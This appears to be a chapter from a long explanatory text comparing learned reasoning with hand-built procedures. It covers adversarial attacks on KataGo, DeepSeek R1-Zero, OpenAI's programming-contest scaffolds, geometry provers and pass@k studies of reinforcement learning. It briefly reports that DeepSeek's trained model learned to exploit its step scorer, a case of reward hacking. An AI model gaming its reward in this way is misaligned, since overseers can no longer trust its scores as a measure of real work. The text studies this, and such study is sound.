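A program can win almost every normal game and still have a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by self-play much as AlphaZero had.

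The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, rewarding it for winning. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started with random parameters and first played an early, weak version of KataGo, then stronger versions as it improved.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, and the game ended with the adversary ahead. After the researchers blocked this trick, they repeated the training and got a second adversary with a different strategy.

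The second adversary starts by building a small group of stones that looks dead. KataGo surrounds the group with its own stones, which gradually form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have seen how to save the ring.

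The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, which the researchers estimate makes it much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million steps, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary is generally a poor Go player. It ranked at about novice level on a public server, and a novice on the research team beat it.

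People can also use the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked program on the server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other people have since used the strategy to beat several programs.

#### Why KataGo misjudges the ring

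In Go, a player captures a group by filling all the empty points next to it. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that programs like his have trouble judging whether groups that loop back on themselves are safe from capture. Such groups are very rare in normal games, so self-play gives a network few examples to learn from.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring itself was the problem. They made pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, with the ring intact in one position and broken in the other. The change barely affected the score and left the best moves and the safety of every group the same, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. Inside the network, the clearest differences appeared in a few channels of one layer. The losses are therefore hard to blame on bad luck or general weakness, because KataGo was responding to a feature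 that hardly affected the correct evaluation.

#### Attempts to fix it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began running 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary rarely won. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved KataGo, and its win rate rose to 47%.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. They first attacked newer versions of KataGo, which had trained on more ring positions. They then spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo against it. Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of an image more directly, and trained it by self-play from scratch. The table gives results for attacks that exploit rings.

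| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder and made them require more computation. A new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round version of KataGo when KataGo used 512 steps of search, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Training this adversary took less than 5% of the computation spent on that version of KataGo. Each defended program still lost to some variation of the ring that a human player would have handled easily. Training against one attack worked well against that attack but failed against others that looked much the same to a person. Tseng and colleagues also found a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones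 and cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

The transformer result makes convolution an unlikely cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only itself may never meet the positions that would expose its mistakes, because its opponent has the same weaknesses. In backgammon, the dice push games into varied positions. Tesauro warned in 1995 that in a game without dice, a program might explore only a narrow range of positions and develop a terrible strategy that still worked against itself. AlphaGo Zero's designers added random noise to its search partly to encourage exploration, and KataGo's training uses a similar method, but this evidently did not produce enough ring positions.

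These results weaken the third premise of the case for learned methods, that a sound verifier keeps long training from going wrong. KataGo's training games were all scored correctly under the rules of Go, but the scores showed only that one copy of the program had beaten another, not that it would play well against every opponent. Anyone who wants to rely on the program therefore has to examine the program itself as well as its results. This distinction also matters for mathematical proofs.

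The same experiments are also evidence that a program learning from wins and losses can find a method that human players have missed. Wang and colleagues gave the adversary no examples of the ring strategy. As far as they know, nobody had used it before, although KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals trained with it. The strategy was good only against a particular kind of opponent, but beating that kind of opponent was what the program was rewarded for.

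### Why games are a favourable case

Self-play suits games partly because the rules are exact, so a program can list every legal move. Programs can also play very quickly. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 per second. Tesauro contrasted games with financial trading, where a program may have only a fixed record of past prices to learn from, and with robotics, where it must deal with physical machinery.

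Games can produce a winner to reward even when the players are very weak. In backgammon, checkers move backwards only when an opponent hits them, so random play eventually produces a winner. AlphaGo Zero's designers stopped any game that reached 722 moves and scored the board as it stood. But a random series of proof steps will almost never reach the theorem, and stopping it early gives no success to reward.

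Self-play also gives a program an opponent of matching strength at every stage, which language models working on mathematics or code usually lack. The games show that programs trained from random play can surpass human experts, but language models have to improve under less favourable conditions.

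## Learned reasoning compared with hand-built reasoning procedures

The best chess program ended up using a learned evaluation inside a search that people had written. Developers of language models can likewise build a procedure around the model that determines when to try again, what to test and which answer to keep, or they can train the model to do these things unprompted. An ideal experiment would test the same model with and without the procedure, both before and after training. The best-known comparisons leave out at least one of those four cases.

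### Checking and backtracking in R1-Zero

DeepSeek did not reward R1-Zero for checking its work, but the model wrote steadily longer traces and more often revisited an earlier step or tried another approach. Three people listed words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's use of them rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

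These word counts are a rough measure. The list includes "but" and "however", which are common in any prose, and a longer trace can contain more of every word. DeepSeek also doubled the length limit at step 8,200, around when "wait" became much more frequent. In the company's showcase example, the model tries to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squares both sides twice, gets a fourth-degree equation, writes that it has had an "aha moment" and starts again. The printed part of the second attempt begins with the same squaring as the first.

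The accuracy figures are better evidence that the training worked. DeepSeek-V3, a conventional chatbot that DeepSeek made from the same base model, scores 39.2% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), about half R1-Zero's 77.9%.

It is less clear that the habits were untaught, because R1-Zero might have picked up some of them from OpenAI answers in the base model's training text. The supplement to the Nature version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), acknowledges this possibility. To test it, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the same examination, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-following version. This suggests that large gains are possible without traces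 from an earlier reasoning model, though Qwen2-Math-7B had also learned from text that people wrote.

### Voting, step scores and tree search

DeepSeek also compared learned reasoning with majority voting, the self-consistency procedure described earlier. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no training in long reasoning, scored 9.3% on the 2024 AIME with single attempts. Taking the majority answer from 64 attempts raised its score to 13.4%. R1, the finished model that DeepSeek developed after R1-Zero, scored 79.8% with single attempts.

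R1 writes far more per attempt than GPT-4o, but that does not explain the whole gap. On a wider set of 2024 contest problems, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, and GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Sixteen GPT-4o attempts use about 11,400 tokens, more than a single R1 attempt, yet voting over sixteen barely improved GPT-4o's score. DeepSeek attributes this to the attempts being independent, so a later one cannot correct an earlier one. Voting finds the right answer only if the model already gives it more often than any other. But the two models differ in many ways besides their reasoning, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from learned checking.

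Voting, a simple hand-built procedure, still helped after training, raising R1-Zero's score from 77.9% to 86.7%. Another standard technique, putting a few worked examples in the prompt, consistently made R1 worse.

DeepSeek also tried to build more structure into the training and gave up on two ideas. One was a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution. The researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, and harder to decide whether an intermediate step was correct. Automatic labels were unreliable, and human labelling would not scale. The model being trained also learned to exploit the scorer. Step scores did help rank finished answers, but in DeepSeek's experiments the benefit did not justify the extra computation.

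The other idea was the kind of tree search that had worked well in Go. DeepSeek prompted the model to divide its answers into marked steps, used a value model (a network that estimates how promising a partial answer is) to guide the search, and trained both models on the results. This loop kept improving AlphaGo Zero's play, but it stalled when DeepSeek applied it to text, where the number of possible continuations grows much faster than in a board game. DeepSeek therefore capped how far the search could extend each branch, which could leave the model stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model was also hard to train, and the search depended on its estimates at every step.

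DeepSeek cautions that these failures do not show the approaches cannot work. They do show that a procedure can be excellent in one domain and a poor fit in another. Tree search with a pre-trained value model could still improve a trained model's answers, so the failure was in using search to improve the model itself over repeated rounds of training.

### OpenAI's programming contests

OpenAI made a more direct comparison at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. Contestants get six problems, each divided into subtasks worth partial credit, and can submit up to 50 programs per problem. The maximum score is 600.

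For the 2024 contest OpenAI built o1-ioi, a version of its o1 reasoning model with extra reinforcement learning on programming. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the hand-built strategy around it:

1. **Divide.** OpenAI split each problem into its subtasks and sampled 10,000 programs for each.
2. **Group.** The model wrote software to generate 256 random test inputs per subtask. Programs that gave the same outputs on all of them went into one group.
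3. **Rank.** A scoring formula combined a learned estimate of quality with penalties for failing tests. OpenAI tuned its weights on problems from earlier years.
4. **Submit.** The system submitted the best program from the best group, starting with the hardest subtasks and rotating among them. Once it had solved a subtask, it used that solution to filter candidates for related ones.

OpenAI later ran o3, a newer model, on the same problems without this strategy. It gave o3 each whole problem, sampled 1,024 programs and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation.

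| Model | Choice of submissions | Limit per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | Random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi | Hand-built strategy | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | No selection strategy | 10,000 | 362 |
| o3 | Most computation | 50 | 396 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. Under the same submission limit, o3 scored 183 points more than the hand-built system. The hand-built selection strategy had added only 57 points to what o1-ioi would have scored with random choice. o1-ioi's candidate programs contained enough correct work for 362 points, so the strategy closed only slightly more than a quarter of the gap between random choice and that total.

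On CodeForces, a contest website with chess-style ratings, the strategy raised o1-ioi's rating from 1,807 to 2,214. A simple filter that rejected programs failing the public tests accounted for 285 of those 407 points. An early version of o3 reached 2,724.

Some of what o3 learned resembles the strategy it replaced. When a program is hard to check, o3 often writes a second, slow program that tries every possibility, then compares the two programs' outputs on small inputs. Human contestants already used this technique, and o3 rediscovered it in training without OpenAI having to specify it.

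The comparison is seriously confounded because OpenAI trained o3 with more reinforcement learning, and the version in the IOI test also had more recent training data. The results do show that a better-trained model can beat an older one supported by extensive human engineering, which is the pattern Sutton described. But OpenAI did not report a score for o3 with the full hand-built strategy, so it remains unclear whether combining the two would work better still.

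### The same model with and without a hand-built loop

A newer NVIDIA experiment supplies part of the missing comparison. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two models with and without GenCorrect, a five-round loop. In each round the model writes up to 200 programs. Software discards the invalid ones, selects ten that differ from one another and submits them. The next round's prompt includes the best score so far on each subtask and three earlier programs to build on.

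The results on the 2025 IOI, where gold required 438.3 points, were:

| Model | One attempt | Best of 200 attempts | GenCorrect, 50 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano-CC (30 billion parameters) | 291 | 461 | 468 |
| Ultra-CC (550 billion parameters) | 304 | 505 | 502 |

The large rise from one attempt to the full loop reflects both the loop's design and the effect of trying many times. The middle column is a fairer baseline because it takes the best score on each subtask from 200 independent attempts, which amounts to submitting all 200. GenCorrect got about the same score with a quarter of the submissions, though it could generate up to 1,000 programs. Its clearest benefit was therefore staying within the contest's submission limit.

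The loop helped the larger model more. Between the first round and the fifth, Ultra-CC gained 158 points and Nano-CC gained 108. Some of the improvement came from making 40 more submissions. If hand-built procedures only compensated for weak models, one would expect the larger model to gain less, but two models with different training are too few to settle the matter. On problems from the 2025 ICPC, a university contest that gives no partial credit, both models stopped improving within a few rounds, perhaps because a bare pass or fail gives little information about what to change.

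GenCorrect also leaves more to the model than OpenAI's 2024 strategy did. Ficek and colleagues give the model every subtask at once and let it choose which to work on, rather than dividing up the problem by hand. They find that this greatly reduces the number of programs needed. But they still organise the attempts into a loop themselves, and they also train the models for that loop on examples of a teacher model refining earlier solutions.

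The team then adapted the larger model and the loop for the 2026 IOI, using the 2025 problems to choose among designs. Under the contestants' time, internet and submission limits, the system scored 535.4, compared with 498.27 for the best human. The run was unofficial and unsupervised. The result is strong evidence that a trained model inside a human-designed loop can outperform the best contestants, but it does not show how much the model and the loop each contributed.

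Developers call the software around a model a scaffold. Some scaffolds in 2026 coordinate many copies of a model as agents. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). GenCorrect is much simpler, so its results provide little evidence about the value of dividing work among thousands of agents. To measure that value, a developer would have to compare the agents' results with those of the same model given the same total computation but no division of labour.

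Scaffolds also depend on the task. OpenAI tested its models on HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 programming projects with no public tests, so the part of a hand-built strategy that filters programs by running such tests could not be used. The reasoning models could still use their learned habits. They outperformed GPT-4o, and o1 succeeded on 63.92% of first attempts.

### A human-designed method in geometry

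Voting and GenCorrect organise attempts at a problem but contain no method for solving it. In 1978, the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published a procedure that does contain a method of proof. It turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations and uses algebra to check whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

A simple example is the theorem that an angle in a semicircle is a right angle. If the ends of the diameter are at (−r, 0) and (r, 0), the assumption that a third point (x, y) lies on the circle becomes x² + y² − r² = 0. The lines from that point to the ends are perpendicular if (x + r)(x − r) + y² = 0, which expands to the same equation, so the theorem holds. In harder problems, the method eliminates variables one at a time by polynomial division and checks whether the remainder is zero.

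In January 2024, DeepMind introduced AlphaGeometry, which combines a language model with a deduction engine built on human-written rules. The language model suggests extra points and lines to draw, and the engine works out what follows. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad, while Wu's method reportedly solved 10.

Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, reran Wu's method and solved 15 problems, even though their software could not express four of the problems in the set. A laptop solved 14 of the 15 within five seconds each.

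| Method | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Wu's method | 15 |
| Wu's method and human-written deduction rules | 21 |
| Average silver medallist | 22.9 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 |
| AlphaGeometry and Wu's method | 27 |

The combinations ran both methods and counted a problem as solved if either succeeded. Wu's method solved two of the five problems that had defeated AlphaGeometry, so the learned system did not cover everything the older method could do. The first published comparison had also greatly understated how well Wu's method performed. The reliability of a claim that learning has overtaken a hand-built method therefore depends on how much effort went into running that method.

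Comparing AlphaGeometry with Wu's method does not cleanly test reinforcement learning against human design. AlphaGeometry's language model learned from 100 million synthetic proofs, without trial and error against a verifier, and the system used human-written rules for every deduction. Wu's method verifies theorems algebraically, in a form that people find hard to read as a proof.

Both approaches have since advanced. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that DeepMind's next version solved 84% of the Olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for the original. The original's lower score on this wider set suggests that the 30 problems had suited it. Later in 2025, *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* reported gold-medal performance using heuristics to add points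 and lines, where AlphaGeometry had used a language model.

### A learned rule for learning

People normally also design the update rule, the formula that turns experience into changes in a program's parameters. DeepSeek's group relative policy optimisation is one example. Researchers at Google DeepMind (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025) replaced this kind of formula with a neural network, which they call a meta-network.

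The meta-network starts with random parameters, so it is useless as a learning rule at first. Many agents use it to learn, each in its own environment. Training software then estimates how small changes to the meta-network would affect the agents' performance and adjusts the meta-network to improve that performance. The meta-network also determines what the agents learn to predict, which nobody specifies in advance.

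Oh and colleagues first developed a rule on 57 Atari games and tested it on two other collections of tasks, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the training set, developed a second rule, and tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, three environments not used to develop either rule. They report that the learned rules beat or performed competitively with the best existing ones on several benchmarks, and that more varied training environments produced better rules. A human-designed rule may still have been ahead in some of the cases described as competitive.

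Some of the unspecified predictions came to track large upcoming rewards and how evenly an agent would later spread its choices among actions. Oh and colleagues consider these predictions a new kind for an update rule to use.

People still chose the environments, the rewards, the form of the meta-network and the method for improving it. The search could not find a rule that needed a different form. Within those limits, the experiment extends Sutton's argument to a part of the meta-method that he had left for people to build. But the agents learned games and other simulated tasks, so the results do not show whether a learned rule would train a language model better than the formula DeepSeek used.

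## Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning the base model lacked

R1-Zero's higher AIME score could reflect new reasoning, or just greater reliability on problems its base model already solved occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart by giving base models hundreds of attempts at each problem and comparing their pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, with the trained models'.

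### Pass@k and crossing curves

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Its pass@k on a test is the average of this chance over all the problems.

Researchers do not know p, so they draw n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and calculate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. Suppose two of ten attempts are correct and k is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 56 of them include only wrong ones, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the first formula would give 67%, but that method underestimates on average.

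Suppose a base model solves each problem in a test with probability 0.01, and a trained model solves 60% of the problems with probability 0.9 each and never solves the rest.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 54% |
| 10 | 10% | 60% |
| 100 | 63% | 60% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful for getting an answer on the first attempt, but from 92 attempts onward the base model solves more problems. In this example, training has made 60% of the problems easy and left the model unable to solve the other 40%.

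However, a crossing shows only the net effect. A model that learned to solve ten problems its base model never could, but lost the ability to solve fifteen others, would produce a similar pair of curves.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such crossings in real models. For mathematics, they tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They also tested models on programming and questions about images. The largest k was 128, 256 or 1,024, depending on the test.

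The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when given one attempt at each. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when both had 128 attempts at each.

In one experiment the researchers followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training on competition mathematics. These are its scores on problems it had not trained on:

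| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Comparisons of individual problems also suggest that reinforcement learning adds little reasoning the base model lacked. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its base model had solved all but one of those.

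A base model given hundreds of attempts might reach correct answers by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems they checked. On the AIME, it had one for five of six problems, excluding one unclear case. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems.

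They conclude that the trained models' reasoning comes from the base model and stays within its limits. But a model trained on R1's written solutions stayed ahead of its base model at every k, which suggests that learning from a teacher can add reasoning that reinforcement learning did not. Their tables contain small exceptions. For example, several training algorithms left the model about one point ahead of the base model at k = 256 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They leave open whether much larger training runs would change the result, though raising the number of attempts per question from 8 to 32 during training already helped a little at high k.

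### Gains from random rewards

If training mostly brings out what a model can already do, even a poor reward might work. *Spurious Rewards*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, reports that random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

The proposed explanation is a side effect of the training algorithm, which limits how far one update can move a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20%. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise only to 0.012, but a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. Random rewards push tokens up and down about equally often, so the limit ends up favoring tokens that were already likely. This model was already likely to write out solutions as computer code without running it. Solutions written this way were more likely to be correct, and their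 share rose from 65% to more than 90%. Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing from training with random rewards.

Other researchers dispute this account. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, describes two alternative explanations. One is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, and on a fresh benchmark only correct rewards gave stable gains. The other is that strong models suffer less from random rewards because they write fewer wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce.

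Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested these explanations on OLMo 2, whose developers publish copies saved at many points during its original training. They took one copy from before the developers switched to more carefully chosen text and one from after. Both copies then learned from the same attempts with the same random rewards. When the earlier copy had written the attempts, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later copy gained 4.5. When the later copy had written them, the earlier copy gained 2.9 and the later copy gained 13.7. The number of wrong answers rewarded by chance was the same for both copies, so it cannot explain the difference. Memorised answers are also an unlikely explanation, because the researchers had generated the arithmetic problems themselves.

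Individual runs varied widely. One raised the later copy's score from 13.5% to 80%, but picking out that run requires an answer key, so the average gains better show what random rewards achieve.

The same study shows that a low score is a poor guide to what a model could learn. Two copies of OLMo 2 scored 3.5% before training, but with correct rewards their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. A large gain from reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence of new reasoning unless researchers also know how the model responds to training with a worthless reward and what it could do before training if given many attempts.

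### Better scoring, longer training and harder problems

The clearest challenge to the crossing result is that some correct answers may be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore count an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. They used another language model to judge the reasoning and checked some of its verdicts by hand.

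Their 32-billion-parameter base model caught up with the trained model by the ordinary measure, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But by the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even at 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on the 2025 exam, which was published after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed much less on MATH-500, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

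This result depends on the judge, which might favour the tidier solutions of a trained model. The programming results avoid that problem, because a program that passes its tests is very unlikely to be a guess. In programming, Wen and colleagues also found that a trained model stayed ahead of its starting model on most versions of a contest benchmark, up to 1,024 attempts. But the starting model had already been trained on R1's solutions, so the comparison does not show what reinforcement learning can add to an ordinary base model.

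Training may also have been too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue that prolonged reinforcement learning uncovers strategies the starting model lacks. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a companion paper, reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score rose by 15.7% after training on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. Some of the improvement on easy problems came from learning to format answers correctly. A starting model can fail every attempt at a problem because it writes correct answers in the wrong format, so a rise from zero is not always a gain in reasoning.

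Cai and colleagues, whose curriculum combines reinforcement learning with a few solutions from a teacher model, report the largest gains at high k. Across five models, ordinary training lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points, while the curriculum raised it by 9.8. The base models had left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts. After training with the curriculum, the models solved 226 of those within 256 attempts but failed to solve 38 that the base models had solved.

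The improvement cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, because each round included between 20 and 43 teacher solutions and the researchers did not test a model that received only those. Some baselines also look too low. One starting model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on the first attempt, though Wen and colleagues relied on the same model to judge AIME solutions. The test settings probably lowered its score.

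### Composing functions

In all these studies, researchers can only guess what the base model learned from its pretraining text. To reduce this uncertainty, some have invented tasks that the text could not have contained.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught 25 small string functions to Llama 3.1 8B. The functions had meaningless names, so the model could not guess what they did. One, func_16, removes a letter that repeats the letter before it, and another, func_15, puts each letter in brackets. Applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives «a»«b». Reversing the order gives «a»«a»«b», because the brackets separate the two a's.

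The model first learned each function from worked examples. The researchers then rewarded it for correct answers to problems that combined two functions. They tested it on combinations of functions they had left out of this second stage. Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on combinations of three functions, and from 1% to 15% on combinations of four.

Another copy of the model learned from the same two-function problems by fine-tuning on correct samples. It attempted the problems, software kept the correct attempts, and the model then trained to imitate them.

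| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct samples | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 64% | 27% |

On easy problems, with one or two functions, the starting model narrowed the gap with the trained model as the number of attempts grew, much as Yue and colleagues had found. On problems with five functions, the gap widened from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suspect that earlier studies missed this because they used problems that base models could already solve with enough attempts. Models have little need to learn new skills when trained on such problems. Yue and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter base model already solved 96.2% of MATH-500 within 256 attempts.

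Better execution of the single functions does not explain the improvement. A third copy practised only single functions and reached about 90% accuracy on them. If combining two functions only required getting each one right, this copy should have solved about 81% (0.9²) of the two-function problems, but it solved fewer than 25%. On three-function problems, more than half of its failures came from ignoring the combination altogether. The copy that had practised on pairs never made that mistake, and most of its errors were in individual functions.

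The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic steps of Countdown solved 17% of three-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning on combined string functions, but not on Countdown, it solved 35%. A model that had the same string training but hadn't learned the basic steps of Countdown failed completely.

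### Merging known rules into shorter procedures

Llama's original training data included a great deal of code, which is full of nested functions, so reinforcement learning may have revived a pattern the model had already learned. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) make this objection in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* and avoid the problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language.

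Each of the language's 20 letters can expand into one or more strings, and each string can contract back into its letter. If c can become "ae", for example, then "ae" can become c. The model's original training data consisted of random chains of these moves, one per step. During reinforcement learning, the model had to contract a long string to a particular letter. It earned a reward if its answer had the right format and ended in that letter, even if some steps broke the rules.

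The model could write only 256 tokens. At the easiest of five difficulty levels, a solution with one rule per step fit within this limit. Each harder level added one step. The table shows how many problems the model solved before reinforcement learning, with 1,024 attempts at each.

| Steps beyond the limit | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 16 |
| 1 | 3 of 16 |
| 2 | 1 of 16 |
| 3 | 0 of 16 |
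| 4 | 0 of 16 |

After reinforcement learning on only the three easier levels, the model could solve problems at the two hardest within 16 attempts. The earlier model had failed all 32,768 attempts at those levels, which puts its average success rate there below about 0.01%.

The trained model got around the limit by merging steps. For example, if "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", the model learned to turn "bae" directly into "a". It also learned to apply unrelated rules to different parts of a string at once. Merged sequences began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single-rule steps by about iteration 12,500. By the end, the model was mostly reusing merged sequences it had found earlier.

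Fine-tuning on correct samples improved the model faster at first and then stalled. It also produced many shortcuts, but most broke the rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the difference to failed attempts, which group relative policy optimisation learns from and fine-tuning ignores. If an invalid shortcut appears in one of the two correct attempts and five of the six wrong ones in the earlier example, fine-tuning teaches the model to copy the correct attempts, including the one with the shortcut. Group relative policy optimisation makes the shortcut rarer because it appears in 83% of the wrong attempts but only 50% of the correct ones.

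The steps the model could build also depended on how its original training data arranged the rules. Merged steps did not reliably develop when contractions seldom followed one another in those data, even when the researchers raised the total share of contractions to match that of a more successful run. The model had to train on chains of contractions as well as learn each rule.

The token limit makes the result less dramatic. The original model had seen every rule that the hard problems required, but it lacked a procedure short enough to fit within the limit. With more room to write, it might have solved some of the problems one step at a time.

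#### The same test on a language model

The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on simplifying logic circuits. They disguised the symbols and taught the model to remove one gate at a time. Reinforcement learning then let it solve 57 of 160 circuits that were too long for this method, using 16 attempts at each. The starting model rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts at each. The software checked every step, and none of the successful solutions relied on an invalid step.

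The next table shows which merged simplifications the trained model used. "Xor" means that exactly one of two inputs is true, so "Y xor Y" is always false.

| Simplification | Needed during reinforcement learning | Correct uses on test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X xor (Y xor Y) becomes X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X and (Y xor not-Y) becomes X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X or (Y xor Y) becomes X | No | 7 of 9 |
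| (X and Y) or X becomes X | No | 0 of 11 |

The first three simplifications all remove an expression whose value never changes. The model extended this idea to a case it had not needed in training, but it never found the last simplification, which works differently. No training problem required that one, so the failure does not show that reinforcement learning could not have taught it.

### More reliable steps

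A model can also start solving long problems without learning anything new about how to combine steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, devised four unfamiliar kinds of algebra. In one, the model adds the positions of three lettered wheels, where A counts as zero and Z wraps round to A, so A, C, Z plus B, B, C gives B, D, B. Models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families practised single operations for 100 training steps and then took tests that required two to five operations.

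Before training, a model failed some of the test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, it solved 22.6% of these problems at least 12.5% of the time, with an average success rate of about 60% on that group. The researchers explain this by multiplying the success rates of the steps in a problem, as in the earlier twenty-step example. Raising the success rate of each of five steps from 30% to 70% raises the chance of completing all five from 0.24% to 17%.

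Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, but the label depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a success rate of 0.24% has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row. Given 1,024 attempts, it would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, and if it did, it would no longer count as incapable. The study did not include fine-tuning on correct samples, so it cannot show whether reinforcement learning was needed. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had previously mastered.

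Training on single steps was enough here but not in the string experiment. A likely reason is that these models could already work through a long calculation and only made too many mistakes along the way, whereas Yuan and colleagues' model often didn't try to combine the functions at all.

### New combinations or new steps

Sharpening makes a model more likely to produce solutions it already produced occasionally. Composition joins steps the model knows into a procedure it almost never produced. Most of the results from Yue and colleagues look like sharpening, with some loss of variety. The string and grammar experiments are good evidence of composition, because the starting models fell far behind or failed completely even with about a thousand attempts. The algebra experiment is between the two, since the models got better at each step, which made long solutions common.

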